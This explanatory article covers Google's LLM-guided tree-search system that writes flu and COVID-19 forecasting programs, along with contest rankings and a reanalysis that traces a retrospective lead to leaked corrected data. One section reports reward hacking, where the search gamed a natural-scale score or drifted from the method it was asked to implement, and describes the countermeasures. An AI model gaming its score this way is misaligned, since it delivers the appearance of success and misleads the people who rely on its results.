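Laboratory data help explain why the December rise was so hard to predict. The table shows the number of positive flu tests, types A and B combined, that clinical laboratories reported to the CDC.

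| Week ending | Positive flu tests | Change from previous week |
|---|---|---|
| 22 November | 3,619 | +76% |
| 29 November | 5,059 | +40% |
| 6 December | 6,537 | +29% |
| 13 December | 12,733 | +95% |
| 20 December | 26,968 | +112% |
| 27 December | 37,979 | +41% |
| 3 January | 28,864 | −24% |

In early December, growth seemed to be slowing, perhaps partly because people put off tests and doctor's visits over Thanksgiving on 27 November. The number of positive tests then nearly doubled in one week and more than doubled in the next. More testing explains some of this increase, but the share of tests that were positive also rose, from 9% in the week ending 6 December to 32% three weeks later.

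FluSight teams forecast admissions rather than test results, but the same pattern would make either series hard to forecast. At the 10 December deadline, the newest weekly data ended on 6 December. A forecaster who assumed that positive tests would keep growing by 29% a week would have predicted about 14,100 for the week ending 27 December. The actual number was 2.7 times as high.

Two weeks later, it was just as easy to forecast too high. At the 24 December deadline, the newest complete week ended on 20 December and growth was at its fastest. Two more weeks at that pace would have brought positive tests to about 121,000 in the week ending 3 January, more than four times the actual number. Real forecasting models are less prone to this error because they also use past seasons to estimate when growth is likely to stop, but past seasons vary too much to pinpoint the week of the peak.

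At the 31 December deadline, the data did not yet show that hospital admissions had peaked. The newest counts were for the week ending 27 December, which turned out to be the peak, so admissions had risen in every recent week. Teams had to forecast admissions for the weeks ending 3, 10, 17 and 24 January. By the next deadline they had one lower count, but it came from a holiday week, when late reports or postponed hospital visits could have caused a temporary dip. A cautious model might well not have forecast a steady fall until more data were available.

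The CDC first published the season's forecasts on its website on 12 December, after four weekly deadlines had passed. The public therefore began using them just as flu was accelerating, and the ensemble's first obvious failure came within weeks.

### Did Google's model see the turns coming?

A model can rank first over the whole season without being the best at forecasting turning points, because most weeks are not turning points. For example, a model with a WIS of 0.20 on the logarithmic scale in 22 ordinary weeks and 0.60 in the five weeks when flu changes fastest would average 0.27. A second model with 0.15 in the ordinary weeks and 0.70 in the other five would average 0.25. The second model would rank higher even though it did worse in the weeks that were hardest to forecast.

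The ensemble's failure to forecast the December rise also does not show whether Google missed it, because the ensemble used the median forecast, which Google's entry alone could hardly move. If Google had forecast a doubling of admissions while most others expected a small increase, the ensemble would have been the same as if Google had forecast a rise only slightly above the middle value.

It may be impossible to compare Google's forecasts directly with the ensemble's national forecasts. Google submitted no national forecasts in the final round, and if it also submitted none in December and January, nobody can reliably build them from its state forecasts. Adding up the upper ends of the states' 95% intervals would assume that every state was near the top of its range in the same week, so the national interval would be too wide unless the states' errors always moved together.

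A fairer test would compare Google's model with the ensemble state by state for the deadlines from 10 December to 7 January. Researchers can do this because the FluSight hub keeps each team's forecasts. They would need to score the rise and fall in hospitalizations separately, because a model that tends to forecast high would look good in late December and bad in mid-January, and an average over both periods could hide the difference.

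## How does Google's AI write a flu forecasting model?

Google's large language model (LLM), Gemini, writes computer programs that forecast flu hospital admissions, rather than making the forecasts itself. A finished program is ordinary Python code that takes in past admissions and produces the quantiles FluSight requires. It can do this every week without using the LLM again.

A system called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) directs the LLM. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues introduced it in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, a September 2025 preprint that *Nature* published on 19 May 2026. They tested ERA on six scientific problems, including forecasting COVID-19 hospitalizations. Martinson and colleagues then used the same approach, a tree search guided by an LLM, to build forecasting models for the 2025–26 season.

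### A problem that a computer can grade

ERA works on problems for which a computer can score any proposed solution with a single number. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI-powered Empirical Research Assistance* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2025), the user must supply a description of the problem, a scoring metric, and data for training and testing the programs. The user can also add ideas from the literature or name methods to prioritise. Flu forecasting fits these requirements because FluSight's rules specify what a forecast must contain, the WIS provides the score, and past hospital admissions provide the correct answers.

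A search begins with one program, which can be very simple. For a task on difficult integrals, Aygün and colleagues started with a plain call to a standard Python routine. ERA gives the LLM the problem description, the existing program, its score and its output logs, and prompts it to write a better version. The LLM may add a component or swap one algorithm for another, according to *AI System Automates Coding for Scientific Research*, an account from Harvard's engineering school. ERA then runs the new program in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and scores it. It adds the program to a tree in which each program branches off from the one it revises. ERA picks a program from the tree for the LLM to rewrite, and the cycle repeats.

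ERA can grade a forecasting program fairly only on weeks whose outcomes the program did not learn from. In the COVID-19 study, the programs learned from data going back to August 2020, and ERA scored them on a later six-week block, called the validation weeks. The team then used the best program to forecast the weeks after that block, and repeated the procedure through the season.

Picking the best of many programs by their scores on the same validation weeks makes the winner look better than it is, because its score partly reflects luck. Suppose 1,000 programs are equally good, with a true average WIS of 30, and luck shifts each one's validation score with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the shifts were independent, the best of the 1,000 would score about 23.5. Programs from one search share much of their code, so the real effect is smaller, but measuring how good the winner is still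 requires testing it on later weeks.

### Choosing which program to rewrite

Keeping only the best program and discarding the rest would have a drawback, as an invented example shows. Suppose a state admits 100 flu patients in week 1 and 150 in week 2, and from week 2 on, three programs each forecast the next week's admissions. Program 1 repeats the latest count. Program 2, a rewrite of program 1, assumes that admissions will grow by the same factor as in the week before. Program 3, a rewrite of program 2, uses the square root of that factor, which damps the growth.

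| | Admitted | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 3 | 210 | 150 | 225 | 184 |
| Week 4 | 240 | 210 | 294 | 248 |
| Week 5 | 220 | 240 | 274 | 257 |
| Average error | | 37 | 41 | 24 |

Program 2 forecasts the early rise well but overshoots near the peak, so its average error is worse than program 1's. The LLM then revised program 2 to produce program 3, which is far better than both. This was possible because ERA keeps every program in its tree, so the LLM can later revise even one that scored poorly.

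ERA decides where to go next by calculating a priority for every program in the tree and choosing the highest:

priority = rank score + c × (1/n) × √N ÷ (1 + V)

The rank score reflects where a program ranks from worst to best. V is the program's visit count, which starts at 1 and rises by 1 for each program descended from it. N is the sum of all the visit counts, n is the number of programs in the tree, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Aygün and colleagues found that c = 1 worked well. They use ranks instead of raw scores so that the same value of c works for tasks measured in different units, such as admissions or percentages.

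The second part of the formula gives a bonus to programs that the search has rarely visited. Suppose a tree holds 101 programs, the visit counts add up to 900, and the rank scores run from 0 for the worst program to 1 for the best.

| Program | Rank score | Visits | Bonus | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best so far | 1.00 | 29 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Sixth best | 0.95 | 1 | 0.15 | 1.10 |
| Middle of the order | 0.50 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

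Of these three, ERA would rewrite the sixth best, because the best program already has 28 descendants and the sixth best has none. If three or four rewrites of the sixth best brought no improvement, its bonus would shrink enough for ERA to return to the best program. The program in the middle has no real chance of being chosen. Bonuses also shrink as the tree grows. With 1,000 programs and visit counts adding up to 15,000, no bonus can exceed about 0.06, so the search concentrates on roughly the top 6% of programs.

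The formula is a variant of PUCT, the rule that Google DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero use to decide which moves to examine. In a board game, the number of legal moves is limited, and the search works down from the current position. A program can be rewritten in endless ways, so ERA compares all the programs in the tree at once and can return to any of them.

ERA stops after a set number of programs and returns the one with the best score. Aygün and colleagues report that scores level off after 300 to 1,000 programs. They allowed 2,000 for each COVID-19 search and 500 for each genomics search, which took about seven hours. The best score jumps when a rewrite introduces something useful, so a search that seems stuck may still improve.

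### One branch from a real search

One well-documented jump of this kind came in the genomics task. Biologists often want to pool single-cell measurements from different laboratories, but each laboratory's equipment and procedures distort the data in their own way. Programs for this task have to remove those distortions while preserving the real differences between cells.

Aygün and colleagues started one search with a summary of a published method called BBKNN, which links each cell to the most similar cells in every batch of data. On the 429th attempt, the LLM combined BBKNN with ComBat, an older method for removing differences between batches, without being asked to. The program ran ComBat first and then BBKNN. The best program from the search scored 14% higher than the best published method on a public benchmark that the search had not used.

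The team then examined the program's parts to find out why it worked. Adding the ComBat step improved the published version of BBKNN as well as ERA's own, so the gain came from combining two existing human methods rather than from a quirk of the new code. With a limit of 400 programs, the search would have ended before reaching that combination.

### Where the ideas come from

Most of ERA's best programs started from an idea that somebody supplied. The simplest way to supply one is in the prompt. For the genomics task, the team gave Gemini the papers describing nine published methods, had it briefly summarize each, and started separate searches from the summaries.

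The team also had ERA rebuild eight models that other groups had submitted to the CDC's COVID-19 hub. The LLM saw only the short public descriptions, each turned into an instruction beginning "Use a". One of these models, UMASS-ar6_pooled, forecasts from the six most recent weeks:

x(this week) ≈ a₁·x(1 week before) + a₂·x(2 weeks before) + … + a₆·x(6 weeks before)

Here x is the fourth root of a state's admissions, and all states share the weights a₁ to a₆. The fourth root brings states of different sizes closer together, which makes it easier for one set of weights to work for all of them. For example, a state with 10,000 admissions has an x of 10, and a state with 16 has an x of 2. The hub's description is three short sentences long, and ERA turned it into a working program. The team chose models that could run on hospitalization data alone, so this test gives little evidence of how well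 ERA would copy a model that depends on wastewater or search data.

ERA can also combine two models. The team gave the LLM the best programs from two earlier searches and asked it to explain how the methods were similar and different. They then added that explanation to the prompt for a new search, with an instruction to combine the best parts of both. The eight COVID-19 models make 28 possible pairs. One successful hybrid joined UMASS-ar6_pooled with CEPH-Rtrend_covid, an epidemiological model that estimates how many people each infected person goes on to infect. Another joined a machine learning model with a historical average for the time of year. Aygün and colleagues suggest that the average gave the hybrid a stable seasonal pattern, so the machine learning part only had to learn short-term departures from it.

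Combining two good methods often fails to produce a better one. In the genomics task, 24 of 55 hybrids beat both parent methods, 22 beat only one, and nine beat neither. That failure rate would make the approach impractical for a human team that spent a month on each attempt, but ERA tries a combination in hours and can tell from the score whether it worked.

Finally, the team asked two other Google AI tools, Deep Research and AI co-scientist, to propose new methods. The table shows how many genomics programs from each source beat every published method on the benchmark.

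| Source of the idea | Programs that beat every published method |
|---|---|
| Existing methods, or no advice at all | 6 of 11 |
| Combinations of two of those | 29 of 55 |
| Deep Research | 4 of 9 |
| AI co-scientist | 1 of 12 |

The numbers are small, but programs based on established methods did at least as well as those based on the AI tools' proposals. In this test, ERA's main strength was improving and combining methods that people had already invented. The COVID-19 results look similar, since ten of the 14 programs that beat the CDC's ensemble in a retrospective test were hybrids of existing models.

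### How much does the search add?

An LLM can write a forecasting program without any tree search, and one out of 1,000 such programs may be very good. Aygün and colleagues therefore compared ERA with the best of 1,000 independent attempts on a flu forecasting task, using five different LLMs. They limited ERA's searches to 128 programs. The table gives the WIS on the validation weeks for the best of three runs of each method. A lower WIS is better.

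| LLM | Best of 1,000 attempts | ERA | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 106.55 | 93.07 | 13% |
| Mistral Medium | 95.73 | 87.98 | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.03 | 84.56 | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 78.04 | 74.55 | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.39 | 72.70 | 21% |

ERA did better with all five LLMs while testing about an eighth as many programs. Its advantage with Claude Sonnet 4.6 is too small to mean much, since scores typically varied by about one point from run to run. The advantage was very large with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ranked third without the search and first with it, so that model was apparently much better at improving a program than at writing one from scratch.

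The choice of LLM mattered about as much as the search. GPT-5's best independent attempt beat the ERA programs from three of the other four models. Aygün and colleagues ran their main experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest of the five on this task, so the same search with a newer LLM could well produce better flu programs. All these scores come from the same validation weeks that guided the search. They show that ERA is good at raising the score it optimizes, but its programs could score worse on new weeks.

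### From single programs to Google_SAI-FluEns

For the 2025–26 season, Martinson and colleagues had the system write models for flu, COVID-19 and RSV. They combined these models, which they describe as methodologically diverse, into ensembles. The flu ensemble is Google_SAI-FluEns, which the CDC lists under the team name Google Science AI. RSV was harder because there was little past data to learn from, but Martinson and colleagues report that the system handled this "cold start".

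Diversity helps an ensemble because different kinds of model tend to make different mistakes. Suppose a state's hospitals will admit 200 flu patients. If one program forecasts 240 and another 170, their average is 205, which is closer than either forecast. If the second program is instead a slight variation on the first and forecasts 235, the average is 237.5, which is barely more accurate than the first forecast alone.

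A tree search does not produce this variety by itself. In another test, Aygün and colleagues ran separate searches on 92 forecasting datasets that varied widely in subject and time scale. The winning programs mostly relied on a few techniques, especially gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. A search builds on whichever programs score best, and the same techniques tend to score best on similar problems. A team can get different kinds of model by starting separate searches from different ideas, as Aygün and colleagues did with their summaries and hybrids.

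Once a program exists, it needs only the newest counts to produce a new forecast, so a team can enter FluSight every Wednesday without running a new search. The forecasts for all three viruses were made before the outcomes were known, so no program could have learned from the data the CDC would later use to judge it.

### Preventing the search from gaming its score

A system that tries thousands of programs will find any weakness in the score it is trying to improve. The score then improves without the programs getting better at the real task, which researchers call reward hacking. Martinson and colleagues looked for ways to prevent it with ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system to find out what it contributes. In these experiments, which used past data, having the search optimise errors on a logarithmic scale prevented reward hacking.

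A score based on raw admissions can mislead a search. Suppose one large state admits 2,000 patients and four small states admit 20 each. Program P forecasts 1,700 for the large state and 18 for each small one. Program Q forecasts 1,800 for the large state and 5 for each small one.

| | Program P | Program Q |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the large state | 300 | 200 |
| Error in each small state | 2 | 15 |
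| Total error in admissions | 308 | 260 |
| Total error in logarithms | 0.58 | 5.65 |

Q scores better than P when error is measured in admissions, even though its forecasts are only a quarter of the actual number in four of the five states. A search that used this score would keep Q and build on it. On the logarithmic scale, Q's error is almost ten times P's.

The choice of scale can affect which program ERA picks, because ERA has to compare imperfect programs using a few weeks of data. On the natural scale, a program can get the best score by happening to fit a few large states in busy weeks. To get the best score on the logarithmic scale, it has to forecast reasonably well in most places. The scale should not matter for a perfect forecaster, because taking logarithms leaves the order of the numbers unchanged, so the true 0.9 quantile gets the best expected WIS on either scale.

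The logarithmic score had another advantage for Google. The leaderboard results that Google Research published in April used it, and the CDC's final ranking probably did too. A search that optimises this score therefore directly targets the measure used to rank the models. Rival teams could do the same, but a model tuned to minimise errors in admissions would be at a disadvantage in such a ranking.

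The second ablation concerned programs meant to follow a scientific theory. In an SIR model, for example, an epidemic slows because fewer and fewer people are still susceptible. An LLM told to write an SIR model could keep the equations but let the infection rate take any value each week. The program would then fit almost any curve and might score better, but its forecasts would no longer depend much on the number of susceptible people.

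ERA's ordinary score depends only on the forecasts, so it cannot detect when a program departs from the theory it was meant to implement. Martinson and colleagues therefore added an automated judge to the search, and report that it kept the programs faithful to the structure of the theories behind them. Such a check also protects the ensemble's diversity by stopping searches that began with different theories from drifting towards the same statistical shortcut.

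Earlier work with ERA shows that the risk is real, though not very common. In the genomics task, experts read the code from 30 searches that were each meant to use a specific method, and found that two of the programs used something else. One was supposed to implement Scanorama but called a ready-made version of a different method. Aygün and colleagues also describe an experiment on a simulated zebrafish brain, in which an unconstrained search produced models that predicted well by relying on statistical shortcuts. When the researchers supplied the brain's wiring diagram, the search recovered the mechanisms that drove the simulation.

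This kind of judge can check only that a program contains the parts a theory requires. The theory may still be wrong, or of little use for forecasting next month's admissions, and forcing a program to follow it may make the program's forecasts worse. In that case, any benefit has to come from the ensemble, or from having code that an epidemiologist can read and interpret.

### How autonomous is the system?

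Martinson and colleagues call their system autonomous and present it as a way to avoid the slow manual work of expert modelling teams. "Autonomous" describes the central loop well, because between the first program and the last, the LLM writes the code, the computer runs and scores it, and a formula chooses what to rewrite. Aygün and colleagues estimate that this cuts the time needed to explore a set of ideas from weeks or months to hours or days. Qian-Ze Zhu, a Harvard doctoral student who worked on ERA, told Harvard SEAS that implementing a single method could once take a week, but researchers can now run several in parallel in a few hours.

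People still made many of the decisions around that loop. The CDC defined the forecasting task, and Google's researchers decided to take part. Dorfman and Brenner name Zahra Shamsi, Sarah Martinson, Nicholas Reich, Martyna Plomecka and Brian Williams as the leaders of the forecasting work. Reich, who runs the public leaderboards, has long experience with the contest. The team also chose to let the CDC include its forecasts in the FluSight ensemble.

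A person also has to judge which data to use and how to prepare it. In the COVID-19 study, the researchers used only hospital admissions and each state's population. They replaced missing values with zeros so that the programs would run, but this makes it hard to distinguish a hospital system that reported no patients from one that sent no report.

The choice of score may be the most important human decision, because the search optimises for whatever the score rewards. Aygün and colleagues acknowledge that devising a good score for a new scientific problem takes expertise and creativity, and that users have to revise it when the search goes wrong. In the ablation on logarithms, for example, ERA could optimise either version of the WIS, but researchers had to compare the two and recognise that one led to reward hacking.

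People can also steer a search while it is under way. In one experiment, Aygün and colleagues wanted a single program that could forecast many kinds of data, from sales to traffic. The LLM wrote all the code. Its first version had an error of 0.82, where 1 would match a simple seasonal forecast. The researchers then allowed the program more settings and advised the LLM to use a software library of public holidays, and the error fell to 0.77. A further search lowered it to 0.734.

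The same team filtered the AI tools' research proposals by hand, chose which existing models to rebuild, and read the finished programs to check that they followed instructions. They had also tuned ERA on 16 practice competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete on prediction problems, and settled on its simple design after trying several that were more elaborate.

"Autonomous" is therefore a fair description of how ERA writes and improves programs, but it overstates how automated a whole forecasting project is. How well the word fits Google's flu entry depends largely on who chose the programs for the ensemble after the search, and whether anyone changed the selection during the winter. Dropping one poor program by hand in December can affect the final rank as much as hundreds of automatic rewrites.

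Martinson and colleagues contrast their system with the CDC's "human-curated" ensembles, but that term exaggerates the difference. A computer calculates the FluSight ensemble by a fixed rule, so people mostly work on the individual models, one of which was Google's.

### What others can inspect

Google has published a basic version of ERA's code, so other researchers with access to an LLM can run the tree search on their own problems. It has also released the best programs for the six problems in Aygün and colleagues' paper, and a website that shows one complete search for each problem. Visitors can follow the tree from program to program, see which lines the LLM changed, and find the rewrites that raised the score the most.

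The six problems include COVID-19 hospitalizations but not flu, so these files do not contain the programs behind Google_SAI-FluEns, though they are useful for studying how ERA works. Scientists who don't want to set up the code themselves can register their interest in Computational Discovery, a research tool that Google announced in May. It combines ERA with AlphaEvolve, another Google system in which an LLM improves programs step by step.

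## Could the ranking be an artefact, as Google's earlier COVID-19 result was?

In Google's earlier study, Aygün and colleagues found that ERA's COVID-19 forecasts for the 2024–25 season were 11% better than the CDC ensemble's. Bracher and Funk re-examined that result in August 2026 and concluded that virtually all of the lead came from better data rather than better forecasting. Google's programs had used corrected hospital counts, while the ensemble's contributors had used the early, uncorrected ones. Researchers call it information leakage when a test uses information that a real forecaster would not have had. The flu ranking can't have the same flaw, because Google submitted its flu forecasts before the corrected counts existed.

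### An 11% lead over the CDC's ensemble

Like FluSight, the CDC's COVID-19 hub collects weekly forecasts of hospital admissions at the same four horizons. Google did not take part in 2024–25. Aygün and colleagues instead produced forecasts for past dates, using the data available on 1 May 2025, and called the model Google Retrospective.

ERA chose the first program using six validation weeks, with reference dates from 5 October to 9 November 2024. That program made the forecasts for 16, 23 and 30 November, and ERA then chose a new program every two weeks until spring. Over the season, Google Retrospective averaged a WIS of 25.9, compared with 29.1 for the ensemble, and it beat the ensemble in most states.

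An 11% lead would have been remarkable, because none of the models that competed live that season beat the ensemble in Delphi's scoring. The ensemble had an average WIS of 35.2, and the next best model, UMass-ar6_pooled, had 37.8, about 7% worse. Delphi's averages are not directly comparable with Google's, but they show that the ensemble was hard to beat under live conditions.

### Fourteen winners in three weeks

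Aygün and colleagues also claimed in their abstract that ERA had generated 14 models that outperformed the CDC's ensemble. They did not mention there that this test covered only three reference dates, 5, 12 and 19 April 2025. Each model made 624 forecasts across four horizons and 52 places, but all of them were for the same few weeks of spring. COVID-19 was also easier to forecast then, as the ensemble's average WIS was less than half its average for the season.

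| Model | Average WIS, 5–19 April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Best hybrid written by ERA | 11.63 |
| CDC ensemble | 12.85 |
| Google Retrospective | 14.39 |

Google Retrospective, which had the 11% lead over the season, was 12% worse than the ensemble in these three weeks. A short test can easily reverse the order of two models, so the 14 wins are weak evidence that any of those models would have beaten the ensemble over a whole winter.

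Luck is another possible explanation, because Aygün and colleagues tested eight rebuilt models, 26 hybrids and several programs based on ideas from AI tools. With that many entries, some would probably have beaten the ensemble even if none was really better. Luck is a less likely explanation for the best hybrid than for most of the others, because it had also come second in the six earlier weeks used to guide the search.

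All 14 winners had access to corrected data. Bracher and Funk reanalysed only Google Retrospective, so their figures don't show how much of the other models' advantage would remain without it.

The same problem affects ERA's copies of other teams' models. Six of the eight copies scored better than the originals, which Aygün and colleagues took as a sign of ERA's skill. But the original teams had forecast live, from uncorrected counts, so even an exact copy of a model could have scored better than the original if it started from corrected counts.

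### What a corrected count is worth

An invented example shows how much a data revision can change a forecast. Suppose a state admits 240 COVID-19 patients one week and 290 the next, but several hospitals report late, so the first published count for the second week is 180. A simple program forecasts the third week by repeating the latest weekly change. The table shows its forecast from each version of the data.

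| | Data at the time | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 240 | 240 |
| Week 2 | 180 | 290 |
| Forecast for week 3 | 120 | 340 |
| Actual admissions in week 3 | 330 | 330 |
| Error | 210 | 10 |

Both columns use the same program. The early count shows a fall, so the program forecasts a further fall, but the corrected count shows the rise that really happened. If one team had to use the early count and another could use the corrected one, the second team would look far more skilful without having a better method.

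Corrections this large do occur. *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*, a presentation of Delphi's work (Shemetov and Weber, 2025), describes some of the season's COVID-19 revisions as "massive" and lists Washington DC, Arizona, Minnesota, Missouri and Hawaii. For flu, it lists New Hampshire, Arizona, Minnesota and Missouri.

Delphi also measured how much corrected data would improve a real model's forecasts. The group ran one of its 2024–25 flu models twice, once with the counts available at each deadline and once with the latest version of those counts. Corrected data improved the score by about 20%, enough to beat every other model in the comparison. The improvement came mostly while flu was rising and around the peak. The two runs did about equally well during the decline.

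Shemetov and Weber present this as the upper limit of what accurate nowcasting could achieve, since no live forecaster can know the corrected counts. They report that a COVID-19 model run on the latest data also generally beat all the others by a good margin. The 20% figure shows that corrected data can produce a lead larger than the 11% that Google reported, although it comes from a flu model and so can't be applied directly to Google's COVID-19 forecasts.

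### The reanalysis

Aygün and colleagues disclosed in their methods section that they had used the May 2025 data for the whole season, "ignoring potential differences in data available at the date of forecast". But they did not estimate the effect, and in their supplement they attributed the better scores to "superior predictive accuracy" rather than "statistical artifacts".

Bracher and Funk found a warning sign in the published results. For the reference date of 28 December 2024, Google Retrospective had an average WIS of 49 and the ensemble had 73. That date accounted for 28% of Google's total lead over the season, and it fell in the Christmas holidays, when the first published counts are especially likely to need correction.

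Bracher and Funk then asked Aygün and colleagues at Google for the underlying forecasts, which they supplied and have since made public. Bracher and Funk compared the models in the nine cases where the latest available count was later revised by the most admissions. Each case is one state in one week. The ensemble's average WIS in those cases was 189, more than twice Google Retrospective's 88. Unreliable early counts had clearly made the ensemble's forecasts worse. These nine cases, out of 1,430, supplied 20% of Google's lead.

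The broader test sorted all 1,430 cases by how much the latest available count later changed. If Google Retrospective were simply the better forecaster, it should also have led where the early counts were accurate.

| Later change in the latest count | Share of cases | Google Retrospective's WIS relative to the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
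| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

The two models were equally good when the early count was almost exactly right, but Google Retrospective was 31% better when the count was wrong by more than 25%. The result is similar when the error is measured in admissions instead of as a percentage. In the 61% of cases where the count changed by no more than ten admissions, Google's lead was only 2%.

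The middle of the table fits the pattern less well. Google Retrospective was 8% better where the count changed by only 1% to 5%, a larger lead than in the next group. Corrections to earlier weeks, which this sorting ignores, may explain part of that. Heavily revised weeks may also differ from others in ways unrelated to the data, for example because many of them fall around holidays. Bracher and Funk did not run a more direct test, which would be to rerun Google's programs on archived copies of the data as they stood each week. But their explanation fits both ends of the table, and Delphi's experiment independently shows that the effect is large enough for that explanation to work.

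Even if Bracher and Funk are right, Google Retrospective roughly matched the ensemble, which they call impressive. In Delphi's scores, no live model did that in 2024–25. In April 2026, Google Research described the result more cautiously than the original paper had, writing that ERA could "match or outperform" existing tools retrospectively.

Even calling the result a tie may be too generous to Google, because the dates in the study suggest another possible leak, which Bracher and Funk do not discuss. ERA chose its first program using forecasts with reference dates up to 9 November, and the last of these forecasts extended to the week ending 30 November. A live forecaster preparing the next forecast, for 16 November, would have had data only up to 9 November. If ERA scored all four horizons for each date, as the paper's list of settings implies, a quarter of the scores behind its choice depended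 on data from after 9 November. The test also included those later weeks. The effect could be small, since the leak would have influenced only which program ERA selected, but it would favour Google.

Bracher and Funk promise to link any reply from Aygün and colleagues in their paper. The August version contains no such link.

### Why the flu forecasts are different

The COVID-19 comparison was unfair because the two sides saw different data. In FluSight, every team works from the same Wednesday release. If late reports make Arizona's newest count far too low, Google gets the same low count as every other team.

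This protection holds only if the forecasts arrived on time. Google's arrived on time for the round of 11 February 2026, when the CDC listed its model among the contributors. Anyone can check the other rounds in the hub's public files.

Live submission also prevents subtler leaks. ERA could not choose a program by its performance in weeks that had not happened yet. The LLM could not draw on articles about the season published after it ended, which is a risk in any retrospective test of a system built on an LLM. Google also had to commit to its entries in advance, whereas researchers working afterwards can try many versions and report the one that did best.

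Corrected data may have been a handicap during the live season. A program that ERA selected using corrected past counts would tend to rely too heavily on the newest count, because the newest counts in its training data had already been corrected. A team can avoid this by training on archived early counts or by adding a nowcasting step. If Google handled unreliable counts better than its rivals, it showed a real forecasting skill that health departments need. Researchers could check this by sorting the flu forecasts by how much the counts were later revised, as Bracher and Funk did for COVID-19. Because the flu forecasts were made live, a lead concentrated in the heavily revised weeks would suggest good nowcasting rather than the leakage it would suggest in a retrospective study.

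Bracher and Funk accept the live results, writing that Google's team has since demonstrated "convincing real-time performance in a genuinely prospective setting". They chose the COVID-19 study as their example partly so that they could criticise the test without casting doubt on ERA itself. They see no contradiction between the two seasons, because Google had substantially revised its method, replacing the single selected program with an ensemble, and because a model's performance relative to its rivals can change markedly over time. For the same reasons, the success in 2025–26 does not show that the 11% claim for 2024–25 was correct.

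Some of the evidence about why the newer system works is still retrospective, including the experiments by Martinson and colleagues on logarithmic scoring and the automated judge. Leakage is less of a concern in those experiments because they compared versions of the same system, which presumably used the same counts. But any improvement could be larger or smaller with live data.

### Who kept the score

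A live contest can still produce a misleading ranking if the person scoring it favours one of the entrants. Google's claims in April relied on the public leaderboards of Nicholas Reich, who also worked on Google's project. Aygün and colleagues also thank him for comments on the COVID-19 study. Google disclosed these connections, but they mean that the leaderboards and the paper are not independent confirmations. RSV had no public leaderboard in April, and Google relied on internal analyses.

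Reich could not have changed the public forecasts or hospital counts, but a leaderboard's operator chooses which weeks, places and models to include and which scale to use, and these choices can decide who comes first. For the 2024–25 flu season, Delphi found that PSI-PROF had the best average WIS, while the team behind UNC_IDD-InfluPaint reported that its own model did. Delphi gives two averages for PSI-PROF, 128.6 from a dashboard of all models and 113 from its own comparison. These differences need not be mistakes, because averages over different sets of forecasts can produce different winners.

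Delphi's scores are therefore a useful check on Reich's. The group enters its own model, CMU-TimeSeries, in FluSight, so it has no obvious reason to favor a competitor. It does have some connection to Google, which Shemetov and Weber thank at the end of their presentation, along with several other companies and the CDC.

During the 2025–26 season, Delphi tracked more than 60 flu models, including both of Google's. It averaged each model's results over that model's own forecasts and also over a common set of forecasts. The common-set comparison leaves out PyRenew, a model from the CDC's forecasting centre, because PyRenew covered too few horizons.

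Delphi scores forecasts in admissions, while Google's April leaderboard results used a logarithmic scale, so a model that leads on both is unlikely to lead because of the choice of scale. But Delphi plots eight-week moving averages, and its February 2026 scores came three months before the last FluSight deadline. These scores track the models during the winter and can't confirm or overturn a ranking for the full season.

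Delphi has a similar page for COVID-19, where Google's live entry, Google_SAI-Ensemble, appears beside UMass-ar6_pooled and CEPH-Rtrend_covid, two of the models that ERA had rebuilt for the retrospective study. This time Google and the original teams forecast under the same conditions, so a Google win over those teams would be much better evidence than the earlier wins by ERA's copies.

The final flu ranking does not depend on Reich or Delphi, because the CDC (2026) evaluates the forecasts itself. The agency had little reason to favour Google, since the result put its own ensemble in seventh place.

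## How much does one first place show?

Google's first place is strong evidence that its model is among the top flu forecasting models, but much weaker evidence that it is better than the other top models. In earlier seasons, good models usually continued to perform well, but the first-place model kept changing.

### Earlier winners

FluSight teams have forecast hospital admissions for five seasons.

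| Season | Top model | FluSight ensemble's rank | Models in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | CMU-TimeSeries | 2nd | 23 |
| 2022–23 | MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH | 5th | 18 |
| 2023–24 | UMass-flusion | 2nd | 28 |
| 2024–25 | PSI-PROF | 3rd at best | – |
| 2025–26 | Google_SAI-FluEns | 7th | 39 |

The ranks for the first two seasons come from Mathis and colleagues, and the 2023–24 ranks come from the CDC. The 2024–25 row uses Delphi's average WIS, measured in admissions, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. PSI-PROF scored 128.6 that season, CMU-TimeSeries 139.7 and the ensemble 140.8.

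No earlier winner is known to have won again the next year. CMU-TimeSeries, the 2021–22 winner, came second in 2022–23. MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, which won that season, had been slightly worse than the baseline a year earlier, with a relative WIS of 1.02. In 2023–24 only UMass-flusion beat the ensemble, so CMU-TimeSeries and MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH can have finished no higher than third. UMass-flusion did not lead Delphi's scoring in 2024–25.

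The rankings are far from random, though. Ten of the teams' models qualified under the same name in both 2021–22 and 2022–23. When these ten are ranked by relative WIS, nine moved by no more than two places between the seasons, and the same two were at the bottom both times. The exception, MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, rose from fifth to first. The rank correlation between the two seasons was 0.83, where 1 means an identical order and around 0 means an unrelated one. On this evidence, Google's model is likely to do well again in 2026–27, but another model could well beat it.

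Even a winning model is often not the best choice for a particular state and week. In the seasons they won, CMU-TimeSeries ranked in the top quarter of models for 42% of its individual forecasts and MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH for 50%, according to Mathis and colleagues. An average model would rank in the top quarter about 25% of the time.

The ensemble's seventh place in 2025–26 is its lowest in the table, but the field of 39 was also the largest. Seventh of 39 is in the top fifth, which is a better relative result than fifth of 18, which was outside the top quarter.

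### A newcomer with experience

Hines and colleagues reviewed ten seasons of the contest and found that no type of model won consistently. In those seasons, the FluSight ensemble was always among the top forecasts, and teams with more years in the contest tended to be more accurate.

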